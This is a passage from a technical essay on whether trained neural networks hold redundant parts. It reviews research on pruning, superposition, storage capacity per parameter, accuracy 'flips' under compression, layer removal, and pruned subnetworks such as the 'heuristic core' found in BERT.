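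Even if a network has several mechanisms for a task, they may not be heuristics. A network with two copies of a correct procedure for addition could lose either one and still add every pair of numbers. Extra copies can still be useful. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes small networks in which wider networks have more "lottery tickets", whose combined output is less noisy. If n copies make independent errors with variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/n. Removing 50 of 100 copies doubles the variance, but only from 0.01σ² to 0.02σ², which a test of accuracy might easily miss.

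The third step is therefore the hardest to support with deletions alone. Nikankin and colleagues could support it for arithmetic because they looked at what each unit responded to. The results on residual blocks and attention heads don't show whether the parts that compensated for one another were different rules, copies or stages of one procedure.

### What the view predicts

If a network holds overlapping heuristics, different pruning runs should sometimes keep different ones. One run on a spam filter might keep a rule that flags links, while another keeps a rule that flags threats. The two pruned filters could have almost the same test score but make different mistakes on new scams. The mistakes shouldn't differ if the two rules were copies of each other or if the deleted weights were unneeded.

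Differences between the mistakes of pruned networks support this view only if each network fails where a particular rule would fail, because two damaged copies of one algorithm can also make different mistakes. The direct test is to prune one network several times, varying only the random choices, and compare the results on inputs where the candidate rules give different answers.

The view also predicts that the losses from pruning will fall mostly on inputs that only one rule covers. One result on arithmetic problems suggests that counting rules won't identify those inputs. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the intact model got wrong had more matching units on average than the ones it got right, the opposite of what they expected. The total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong. An input could therefore be covered by many rules and still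 depend on a single strong one.

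## The view that little is redundant and pruning hides its losses

The fourth view is that a well-trained network has little redundancy. On this view, the deleted weights were useful, but the usual tests leave out the inputs for which the network needed them, just as the English-only test never activated the spam filter's Portuguese unit.

### Why training might fill every parameter

However much a language model has learned, one more fact or rule would still improve its predictions. Suppose a model learns an efficient general method with a tenth of its weights. The other nine tenths can still lower the loss, so training uses them for the next most useful rules. When the rules run out, the model can memorize more text. A classifier of handwritten digits may run out of things to learn, but a model of the whole internet probably never does.

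This argument comes partly from an online exchange about why larger networks do better. One side held that a larger network mainly gives training more places to find a simple solution, as the lottery ticket results seem to imply. The other side objected that trained networks should then be massively compressible, and more so as they grow, whereas well-trained language models seem to have only a modest share of unused parameters. The first side replied that winning tickets do offer such compression, though it takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and that larger models had proved more compressible in studies such as the 2023 work by Lotfi and colleagues. The objectors answered that when a network looks highly prunable, it is usually undertrained or the researchers have accepted a large loss of quality. Lotfi and colleagues' compressed models are a fair example of such a loss.

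The exchange also covered what kinds of knowledge use up a model's capacity. Some knowledge, like much of mathematics, follows from a few principles and takes little capacity to store. History and biology consist largely of details that nobody could work out from the rest. If a language model uses most of its capacity for such details, pruning should damage them first.

The argument's weak step is assuming that training does use these weights because it could. A unit that outputs zero for every input gets no signal from gradient descent, however much the network still has to learn. One participant also suggested that spare capacity might be spread across the network, so that deleting single weights would not reveal it. Matveev and colleagues later found something similar in small networks. The argument therefore needs measurements of how much of their capacity trained models use.

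### How much a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the details are random, a model can't infer them and has to store them. A detail with n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits, so a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities takes 16 bits, and a whole biography takes about 48 bits, not counting the name.

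They turned these details into English sentences and trained language models only on those sentences. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must contain. Models of different sizes, depths and widths all levelled off at about two bits per parameter when training presented each fact about 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters holds roughly four million biographies. With only 100 presentations per fact, the models held about one bit per parameter.

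*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts storage capacity at two to four bits per parameter. It cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits, from models that memorized their data until they reached capacity and only then began to generalize.

These results partly support the view, because capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a larger model uses its extra parameters if there are enough facts to learn. But Allen-Zhu and Li didn't delete any weights, and two bits per parameter is an average, which a model could reach by storing four bits in each of half its weights and none in the rest.

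Their results on rounding are more direct evidence of a limit. Storing each weight in 8 bits did not reduce the model's capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut the capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. The model therefore lost about two thirds of its facts, even though it kept all its weights.

It is harder to say whether ordinary text fills a model. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which might mean the largest models have plenty of room. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. Junk text also competes for space. When it made up seven eighths of the training text, models stored only a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge that appeared 100 times in training.

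### Full use of neurons that look removable

A layer can be in full use even when half its neurons seem removable. This is because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to record whether a text is about sport, botany or medieval law. It can give each topic its own pair of outputs, pointing 120 degrees apart:

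- sport: (1, 0)
- botany: (−0.5, 0.87)
- medieval law: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer checks for a topic by multiplying the two outputs by that topic's pair of numbers and adding the products. The right topic scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so two neurons can distinguish three topics perfectly as long as each text has only one topic.

If someone deletes the second neuron, the first still outputs 1 for sport, but it outputs −0.5 for both botany and medieval law, so no later layer can tell those two apart. If 98% of the test texts are about sport and the network guesses between the other two topics, it still gets 99% right. Judged by the test score, half of the layer appears redundant, although the network had been using both neurons.

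Superposition works best when features seldom occur together, so it suits large numbers of rare features. Pruning could therefore cause hidden losses, but this doesn't show how common they are in real models. Separate research gives reason to expect that pruning damages rare features first.

### Why rare tasks would go first

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, began with a simple network that has to learn several tasks at once and has room for only N features. They proved that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

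utility = (frequency of the task) × (importance of the feature within the task)

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's most important feature has a utility of only 0.05, so a network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task. A network with room for five also learns this feature, because the common task's fifth feature has a utility of only 0.04.

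Although Huang and colleagues did not prune anything, their ranking suggests what pruning would do. In the network with five features, deleting the feature for the rare task raises the average loss the least, by just 0.05, but it removes everything the network had learned about that task. A pruning method that minimizes the average loss would therefore choose this feature to delete.

They then tested the idea on OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed two invented tasks, one of which was comparing two tokens according to a hidden ranking, into ordinary training text at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. Smaller models made some progress whenever examples of the rare task appeared, but updates from ordinary text overwrote it before the next examples arrived. Those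 updates often overlapped with the direction of change that the task required in the 20-million-parameter model, but hardly did in the billion-parameter model.

On this account, a larger model uses its additional weights to retain things that few inputs test. But the account also allows for spare capacity. Larger models retain rare tasks partly because they have learned the common ones so well that the common tasks no longer compete for capacity. If a model had more capacity than it needed for the useful features in its data, the excess would go unused. Huang and colleagues also note that they did not study larger models or models trained for unusually long, and that theirs is only one of several explanations for the benefits of size.

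### What an average score leaves out

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined whether pruning damages image classifiers unevenly. On ImageNet, they trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of several sparsities, deleting the smallest weights gradually during training. They tested whether each of the 1,000 classes had gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall average. They also counted the test images for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones.

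| Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change (of 1,000) | Images with a different majority answer (of about 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The results at 30% sparsity are close to what chance would produce. A test at the 5% significance level should flag about 50 of 1,000 classes even if pruning had no effect. Storing the weights in 16 bits, which lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, affected 58 classes and 2,019 images. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the effect is far too large to be chance. The classes that got worse also lost more accuracy on average than the others gained, so a small drop in overall accuracy hid larger drops in some classes.

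The affected images were hard. Dense networks classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 images, they judged that 44% of the affected ones called for a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. That fits the view that pruning damages knowledge of unusual cases. But they also thought that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, and that 59% showed several objects, where more than one answer could be reasonable, so a changed answer isn't always a loss. And because Hooker and colleagues pruned during training, some of the sparse networks may never have had the knowledge that pruning appears to have removed.

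Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the test on text, using BERT and an older kind of language model. They compared eight pruning methods on four tasks, with 30 training runs for each setting. In one task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another. With the method that generally preserved accuracy best, the BERT models' majority answer changed on 5% of the test items at 50% sparsity and on 13% at 90%. The affected texts tended to be longer and contain more difficult words.

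In the two tasks where Tropeano and colleagues checked, however, the damage fell roughly equally on frequent and infrequent classes, except for the most frequent ones. Difficulty seems to predict the damage better than rarity does. They also conclude that pruning harms the examples that matter most for learning, but they measure importance by how far a model's answer is from the correct label during training, and ambiguous and mislabelled examples also score highly on that measure. The models are also small and were each trained for one task, so they have learned less that pruning could remove than a general-purpose language model has.

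For larger models, the best evidence of hidden changes comes from comparing answers one by one. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or the reverse. Most of their experiments were on quantization. Across six methods and seven tests, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. In a smaller experiment, they pruned Llama-2-13B with Wanda. As they removed more weights, flips increased steadily while accuracy hardly changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

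Dutta and colleagues use the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, to explain why so many wrong answers become right. Compression adds noise, which changes the answer only if the margin is small, and margins are smaller when the model is wrong. In Llama-2-70B, one form of 4-bit rounding changed 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and compression changes 5% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. The model loses 30 right answers. If half of the 60 changed wrong answers become right, it gains 30, and its score stays at 600.

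Perplexity can similarly hide changes, because a lower probability for one token can offset a higher probability for another. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites another recent study that found that individual answers differed even though accuracy was unchanged.

But a flip on a question where the model was almost undecided isn't much of a loss. Flips show that the pruned model computes a different function, but they don't show that it has forgotten anything. Dutta and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence from conversations, where GPT-4 rated the replies of compressed models with many flips as worse, though this evidence again comes from quantized models.

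### Facts and hard questions

If facts fill most of a model's capacity, pruning should damage the recall of facts before more general skills. Jin, Clement and colleagues tested this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2024), mainly on four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, which they pruned with SparseGPT and did not retrain. For each task, they looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value.

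For trivia questions with no supporting text, the limit was 30% of the weights on one test and 40% on another. It rose to 50–60% when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, and to 70% when the passage contradicted a well-known fact and the models had to follow the passage. The limit was 60% on a task that could not depend on stored facts. The prompt for that task gave pairs of numerical inputs and labels, and the models had to work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

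Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared dense models of different sizes. A smaller model was much worse at recalling facts but almost as good at using information in the prompt. So the loss of facts seems to come from having fewer parameters, as the work on bits per parameter would suggest, and not just from rough pruning.

Still, if facts were stored evenly across all the weights, with no redundancy, deleting 30% of the weights should eliminate far more than 5% of the correct answers. SparseGPT's adjustments to the remaining weights may preserve some facts. Trivia questions also tend to be about fairly well-known people and events, which the training text probably mentioned many times. A test of obscure facts might show losses with fewer weights removed.

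Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, named after DNA that biologists once thought useless, argued more broadly that small weights matter most for difficult tasks. In one experiment, they deleted the smallest weights from Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and tested it on MMLU. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model could lose about 14% of its weights without any drop in accuracy, but with no examples, losing that many made it less accurate. Accuracy also fell more when the model had to answer from memory than when the prompt contained the answer, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' results.

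Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Yin and colleagues also made questions harder by offering four options instead of two, and reported each loss as a share of the dense network's score. Suppose a model knows half of the answers and guesses the rest. It scores 75% with two options and 62.5% with four. If pruning destroys all of its knowledge, the scores fall to 50% and 25%, so the relative loss is 33% with two options and 60% with four, even though the model has lost the same knowledge. Magnitude pruning is also a crude method for language models, but Yin and colleagues saw the same trend with SparseGPT and Wanda, which tended to help more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

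### Removing whole layers

The removal of entire layers gives the sharpest contrast between what a test reports and what a model has lost. Because of skip connections, a block of layers that changes its input very little can disappear with hardly any effect on the next layer. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this idea to choose which layers to delete. They measured the change across a block by the angle between the vector x that enters it and the vector y that leaves it:

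d = (1/π) · arccos(x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖))

The distance d is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. To delete n layers, the method works as follows:

1. Run sample texts through the model, and compute d at the last token for every block of n consecutive layers.
2. Average over the texts and find the block with the smallest d.
3. Delete that block and connect the layer before it to the layer after it.
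4. If necessary, "heal" the model with a little more training.

The smallest distances were mostly among the deeper layers, but not at the very end, because the final layer usually changes its input a lot. For healing, Gromov and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

Models in the Llama-2 family kept nearly all of their accuracy on MMLU until about 45–55% of the layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. A yes-or-no reading test gave similar results. With healing, deleting the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well as using the measurements to choose which layers to delete. Gromov and colleagues concluded that either the deeper layers are poorly used or the shallow ones hold most of the knowledge.

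Other measures showed damage much earlier. Even after healing, the loss on next-token prediction rose steadily with each cut, without a jump where the MMLU score collapsed. Dutta and colleagues found that flips on MMLU rose almost linearly as they dropped layers from Llama-2-13B, while accuracy barely moved. When Gromov and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B, its scores on GSM8K (school maths problems) and HellaSwag (multiple-choice common-sense questions) began to fall as soon as they removed any layers.

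Their conclusion about knowledge also has to be reconciled with the finding that pruning more than 30% of the weights hurts the recall of facts. The tests may explain part of the difference, since choosing among MMLU's four answers is easier than producing a name from memory. The pruning methods also differ, since removing deep layers leaves the shallow ones untouched, whereas SparseGPT deletes weights in every layer.

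The measured loss from pruning can depend on how a test is scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in different ways. When they compared only the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, just the first few layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops. Gromov and colleagues had found that MMLU scores held up after pruning even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. But the unpruned network scored only about 43% in that format, compared with 69% in the usual one, so its score had less room to fall.

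In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied how pruning harms text generation by removing one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing some layers made little difference, and the models mostly still summarised news articles well. But removing certain single layers made them much worse at maths or programming, and these layers differed between models and tasks.

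Some of the worst drops in maths came where the text was still fluent, so the models had not simply lost the ability to write coherently. One pruned model set out a word problem correctly and then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. To test arithmetic separately from writing, Shrestha and colleagues used questions with one-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", and looked only at the next token. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still lowered accuracy substantially. In programming, removing certain layers led to mismatched brackets.

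These failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the layers were idle, but a milder form of redundancy is still possible. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that computations in the second half of a model's layers depend very little on one another, which may be why a model can lose several of those layers and still rank four answers correctly.

### What retraining brings back

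Retraining can recover some of these losses, although that doesn't show that the deleted weights were idle.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the values of the small weights matter, or only the freedom to adjust them. They trained RoBERTa on various language tasks in several ways. In one version, they froze the small weights at their existing values. In another, they deleted the small weights and let them grow back during training. The frozen version did better. They could freeze up to 90% of the weights on easier tasks, and up to 70% on harder ones, without losing performance. The regrown weights did not restore the original performance, so the old values evidently held something that the new training could not replace.

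Yin and colleagues overstate this damage by calling it irreversible. They retrained on the data for one task, which contains only a fraction of what the model learned in pretraining. Retraining on general text can restore far more, as it did for heavily pruned versions of LLaMA-2-7B.

Shrestha and colleagues tried to repair models that had lost a quarter of their layers by training them on the original models' answers to a large set of prompts. This worked much better than training on answers from standard datasets. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required a written answer.

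They then made the test as favourable as they could, training all the remaining weights on the original model's solutions to GSM8K problems and testing on other problems from the same set. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. The first two models regained most of their lost ability, but all three still scored well below their original levels. After the more general retraining, the pruned models still made mistakes in one-digit arithmetic and wrote code with unmatched brackets.

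Shrestha and colleagues found that more training did not close the gap in Minitron, a published version of Llama-3.1-8B with half of its layers removed. Its developers had retrained it on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original model. Even after further training on the original model's answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. Accuracy on one-digit arithmetic fell from 58% to 13% after pruning and did not recover with the additional training.

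Shrestha and colleagues treat this only as suggestive evidence, because Minitron lost twice as many layers as their own models and its developers trained it differently. The developers also reported better results after further training, some of it on maths and code, so the missing skills may be recoverable with the right data. The pruned model was retrained on 94 billion tokens, less than 1% of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta pretrained Llama 3.1, so it had far less text from which to relearn arithmetic.

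## Whether the subnetworks that pruning finds are separate heuristics

Pruning one network several times, with different random choices each time, directly tests the heuristics view. It can also help show whether the heuristics are independent alternatives or build on one another.

### Competing subnetworks in grokking

The clearest support for the idea of independent rivals comes from grokking, or delayed generalization. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on a parity task. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer was the product of the numbers in three fixed positions. The networks had to learn the positions from 1,000 examples. They soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, their accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%.

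To measure how many units a network relied on, Merrill and colleagues deleted the units with the smallest incoming weights and stopped just before any prediction changed. They call the number of units left "effective sparsity", although a higher number means a denser network. This number fell by orders of magnitude just as the networks began to generalize. The final networks needed only 6 of their 1,000 units in three runs and 8 in the other two.

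These numbers make sense for parity. Three inputs have eight combinations of signs, so eight units are enough, one for each combination. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-unit solution, and they suspect that the networks learned something similar. A four-unit solution exists too, but training never produced it.

The few units that took over had been inactive while the network was memorizing. Just before the jump, their weights began to grow quickly, and the previously dominant units faded. Merrill and colleagues conclude that two "largely distinct" subnetworks compete during training: a dense one that fits the training data and a sparse one that generalizes. Even the dense one may do more than memorize. When they trained small transformers on addition, accuracy before the jump was about what one would get by looking up each sum in the training data with its two numbers swapped.

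If language models learn in the same way, two predictions follow:

1. The model contains disjoint subnetworks that solve the task in different ways.
2. The effective size falls when the model begins to generalize, because a sparse solution replaces a dense one.

### Pruning one language model twelve times

*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) tested both predictions on BERT, which was fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on this task by taking a shortcut and guessing that the second sentence follows if it repeats words from the first. The in-domain test contained pairs like those in the training data. The out-of-domain test, HANS, contains pairs that other researchers wrote so that such shortcuts would fail. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", and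 "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran". The paper focuses on HANS pairs in which the second sentence does not follow, so a model that uses only the shortcut scores close to zero on them.

They then froze the weights and searched for masks over whole attention heads and whole blocks of ordinary units. They gave each head and block a mask value between 0 and 1, and used gradient descent to adjust these values to keep the pruned model's output probabilities close to the full model's while deleting a set share of the parts. They then rounded the values to 0 or 1. They replaced each deleted head's output with its average over the training data. They ran the search 12 times with different random seeds. It never deleted a block of ordinary units, so the subnetworks differ only in their heads, and sparsity here means the share of heads removed.

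At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks were within three points of the full model's in-domain accuracy of 83.3%. On the "if" sentences, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model.

The subnetworks had different strengths. One scored 50.2% on the "if" sentences and 19.5% on sentences with swapped roles, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%. Some subnetworks may have scored higher on these sentences because they answered "follows" less often in general, without handling grammar any better. But that can't explain the whole pattern, because it should have raised both scores together. So pruning runs that perform alike on the usual test can keep different abilities, much as the heuristics view predicts.

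At 70% sparsity, in-domain accuracy was still 74–76%, but almost no subnetwork generalized to any of the out-of-domain cases. On pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, these subnetworks did slightly better than the full model. Generalization declined steadily as sparsity increased, and no subnetwork with more than 30% of its heads removed generalized as well as the full model. Many useful heads would therefore have looked nearly redundant on the in-domain test alone.

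Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize when two questions have the same meaning. This evidence is weaker because even the full model scored only 14.8% on misleading pairs such as "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?"

### A shared core instead of rivals

Neither prediction held for BERT. Nine of its 144 heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, 12 at each sparsity. If each search at 70% sparsity had kept heads at random, the expected number common to all 12 would have been

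144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008

For the second prediction, Bhaskar and colleagues defined effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given test is within three points of the full model's. They measured it repeatedly during fine-tuning. Effective size stayed roughly level on in-domain tests but rose steeply on out-of-domain tests as the model began to generalize, whereas in the parity networks it had collapsed. The subnetworks found just before generalization began already contained the nine shared heads.

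Part of this rise comes from the measure itself. Before the model generalizes, it does poorly on the out-of-domain test, and a small subnetwork that uses only the shortcut can match that poor performance. The rise is therefore evidence against a sparse solution replacing a dense one, but a large, separate solution could still have taken over. Removing the shared heads from the full model tests that possibility better.

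| Heads removed from the full model | In-domain accuracy | Swapped roles | Misleading prepositions | "If" sentences | Reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Core head in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| Core head in layer 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |
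| Three core heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

Removing three of the heads behind the shortcut almost eliminated correct answers on swapped roles, while in-domain accuracy fell by only three points. If the general rule were separate from the shortcut and competed with it, removing those heads should have left the rule intact and might even have helped it.

A simple design would behave like this. Suppose one head marks words that occur in both sentences, and a later head uses the marks to check whether any of those words have changed roles. If any have, the later head subtracts 2 from the total. Another part of the network adds 1 if the sentences share a topic, and a positive total means "follows". The sentences about the doctor and the president get 1 − 2 = −1, which is correct. Removing the checking head changes the total to 1, which gives the wrong answer.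 Removing the marking head does the same, because the checking head then has no marks to use. If the checking head could find the repeated words itself, removing the marking head would leave the total at −1.

Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine shared heads the "heuristic core". Four of them link words that occur in both sentences, and most of the others attend to neighbouring words or to the marker between the sentences. On this account, BERT first learns simple features that support the shortcut, then generalizes by adding heads that use those features to handle exceptions. The runs at 50% sparsity all kept the same core but different sets of exceptions.

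Bhaskar and colleagues report that removing the three early heads together did more damage than the separate removals combined. Their figures show this for swapped roles (83 points against 76) and narrowly for prepositions, but not for the other two kinds of sentence. Removing the core head in layer 10 raised accuracy on "if" sentences from 33% to 41%, so that head seems to promote the shortcut rather than support the exceptions.

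Shared heads are also weak evidence of a shared method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task. Five of BERT's nine core heads also appeared in every subnetwork for the question task, so they may simply be useful for comparing any two sentences. The main evidence for a layered design comes from the removals.

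RoBERTa, a similar model, gave much the same results. It had 11 shared heads, and its subnetworks at 50% sparsity scored between 46% and 87% on swapped roles, compared with 99% for the full model. GPT-2 fits the pattern less well, since its subnetworks averaged 34% on "if" sentences at 60% sparsity but 27% at 40%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts for answering "does not follow".

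Pruning might still find separate rules if researchers search for them. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes searches in small transformers that learned to turn statements into questions. One search used 100 examples that require the correct grammatical rule, and another was for a subnetwork that follows a simpler rule based on word order. The paper reports subnetworks that generalize differently, with untrained networks as controls because a mask can itself create behaviour. Bhaskar and colleagues searched only for subnetworks that imitate the full model, so they could have missed a good general rule that the full model only partly uses.

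### Signs of the same pattern in larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole *Heuristic Core* experiment in a larger language model. The paper warns that models with 7 billion or more parameters may generalize differently.

The nearest parallel is work on an even simpler heuristic, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for masks over single weights that would make a trained model behave like this heuristic, and found them in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. In the billion-parameter Pythia, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights (excluding those that convert tokens to and from vectors) was enough, and its loss on each token had a correlation of 0.96 with the heuristic's. The best subnetworks levelled off at about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model.

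Chang and Bergen also pruned the same model to imitate its own full output. The resulting subnetwork, with 0.93% of the model's weights, contained 38% of the weights in the single-token subnetwork, 15 times as many as expected by chance. When they removed the single-token subnetwork from the full model, the model just repeated one common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

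This looks like a heuristic core at a larger scale. The model still contains the simple rule long after its predictions have become more sophisticated, and it depends on the weights that implement the rule. Extracting the rule also takes more weights later in training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may have partly adapted those weights for subtler predictions. But they did not test whether pruned models generalize differently, which was the most distinctive finding in BERT.

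*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends the search for circuits to Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as choosing the right name or pronoun. It reports that its pruning method selects largely the same attention heads with different random seeds. This fits the idea of a common core, although the method itself could also cause the agreement between seeds.

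### Several circuits for one behaviour

Other searches have found many different circuits for the same behaviour, which might suggest that the circuits are independent rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "one or the other but not both". The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave perfect answers on their own. On average, each of these could be consistently interpreted as a set of logical steps in 536 different ways.

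Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of valid circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, even with the densest circuits left out. A search of the last few layers of a network that told handwritten zeros from ones found 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts don't show that a network contains thousands of separate heuristics. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and circuits in such tiny networks must share many of their parts.

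Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the name-copying task and overlap as little as possible. In this task, the model continues a sentence about two people with the right name. After finding one subnetwork, they searched for a second, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared 96. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 connections.

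The subnetworks found in 20 such searches had only 11 connections in common. Those 11 alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them alone did so 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without those three, the average accuracy of the 20 subnetworks fell to 52%. Chen and colleagues still reject an essential core, because they found good subnetworks without the three connections when they treated the task's two word orders separately. For the whole task, however, their results look more like a small core with many optional additions than 20 competing subnetworks.

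The number of circuits a search finds also depends on what the circuits must preserve. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues required each subnetwork to imitate the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The two least similar subnetworks shared 34% of their combined connections. When a subnetwork only had to choose the right name, the lowest overlap was 6%. Similarly, when Méloux and colleagues increased the number of logical functions they trained a network on from one to four, the number of explanations per function fell.

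Testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the others is a better way to distinguish competing mechanisms from variants of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using words of different frequencies and fresh examples each time. The circuits contained different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

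Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorized answer. The same tests did detect separate rules in these models, so their negative result is informative, though it covers only simple tasks.

Circuits transferred less well in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which applied a similar test to different versions of the same task, in models that included Qwen2.5-7B. A circuit from one version worked on another in fewer than half of the pairs. In some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other's version, which suggests that the models use different mechanisms for the two versions. But these mechanisms handle different inputs, so if pruning removed one, the other could not necessarily replace it.

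### Circuits in models trained to be sparse

If pruning isolated one rule from several competing ones, the remaining units should be easier to interpret. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) found no such improvement in ResNet-50, an image classifier. It counted a unit as interpretable if the image regions that activated it overlapped enough with regions that people had labelled with a concept, such as a texture or an object. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until roughly 17% of the weights were left, then fell along with accuracy. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. Frankle and Bau retrained the network from an early point in training after each round of pruning, so it may have relearned some of these concepts.

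Circuits become much simpler when a model is sparse throughout most of its training. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. At the same task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

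One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit had 12 nodes (such as single neurons or attention channels) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

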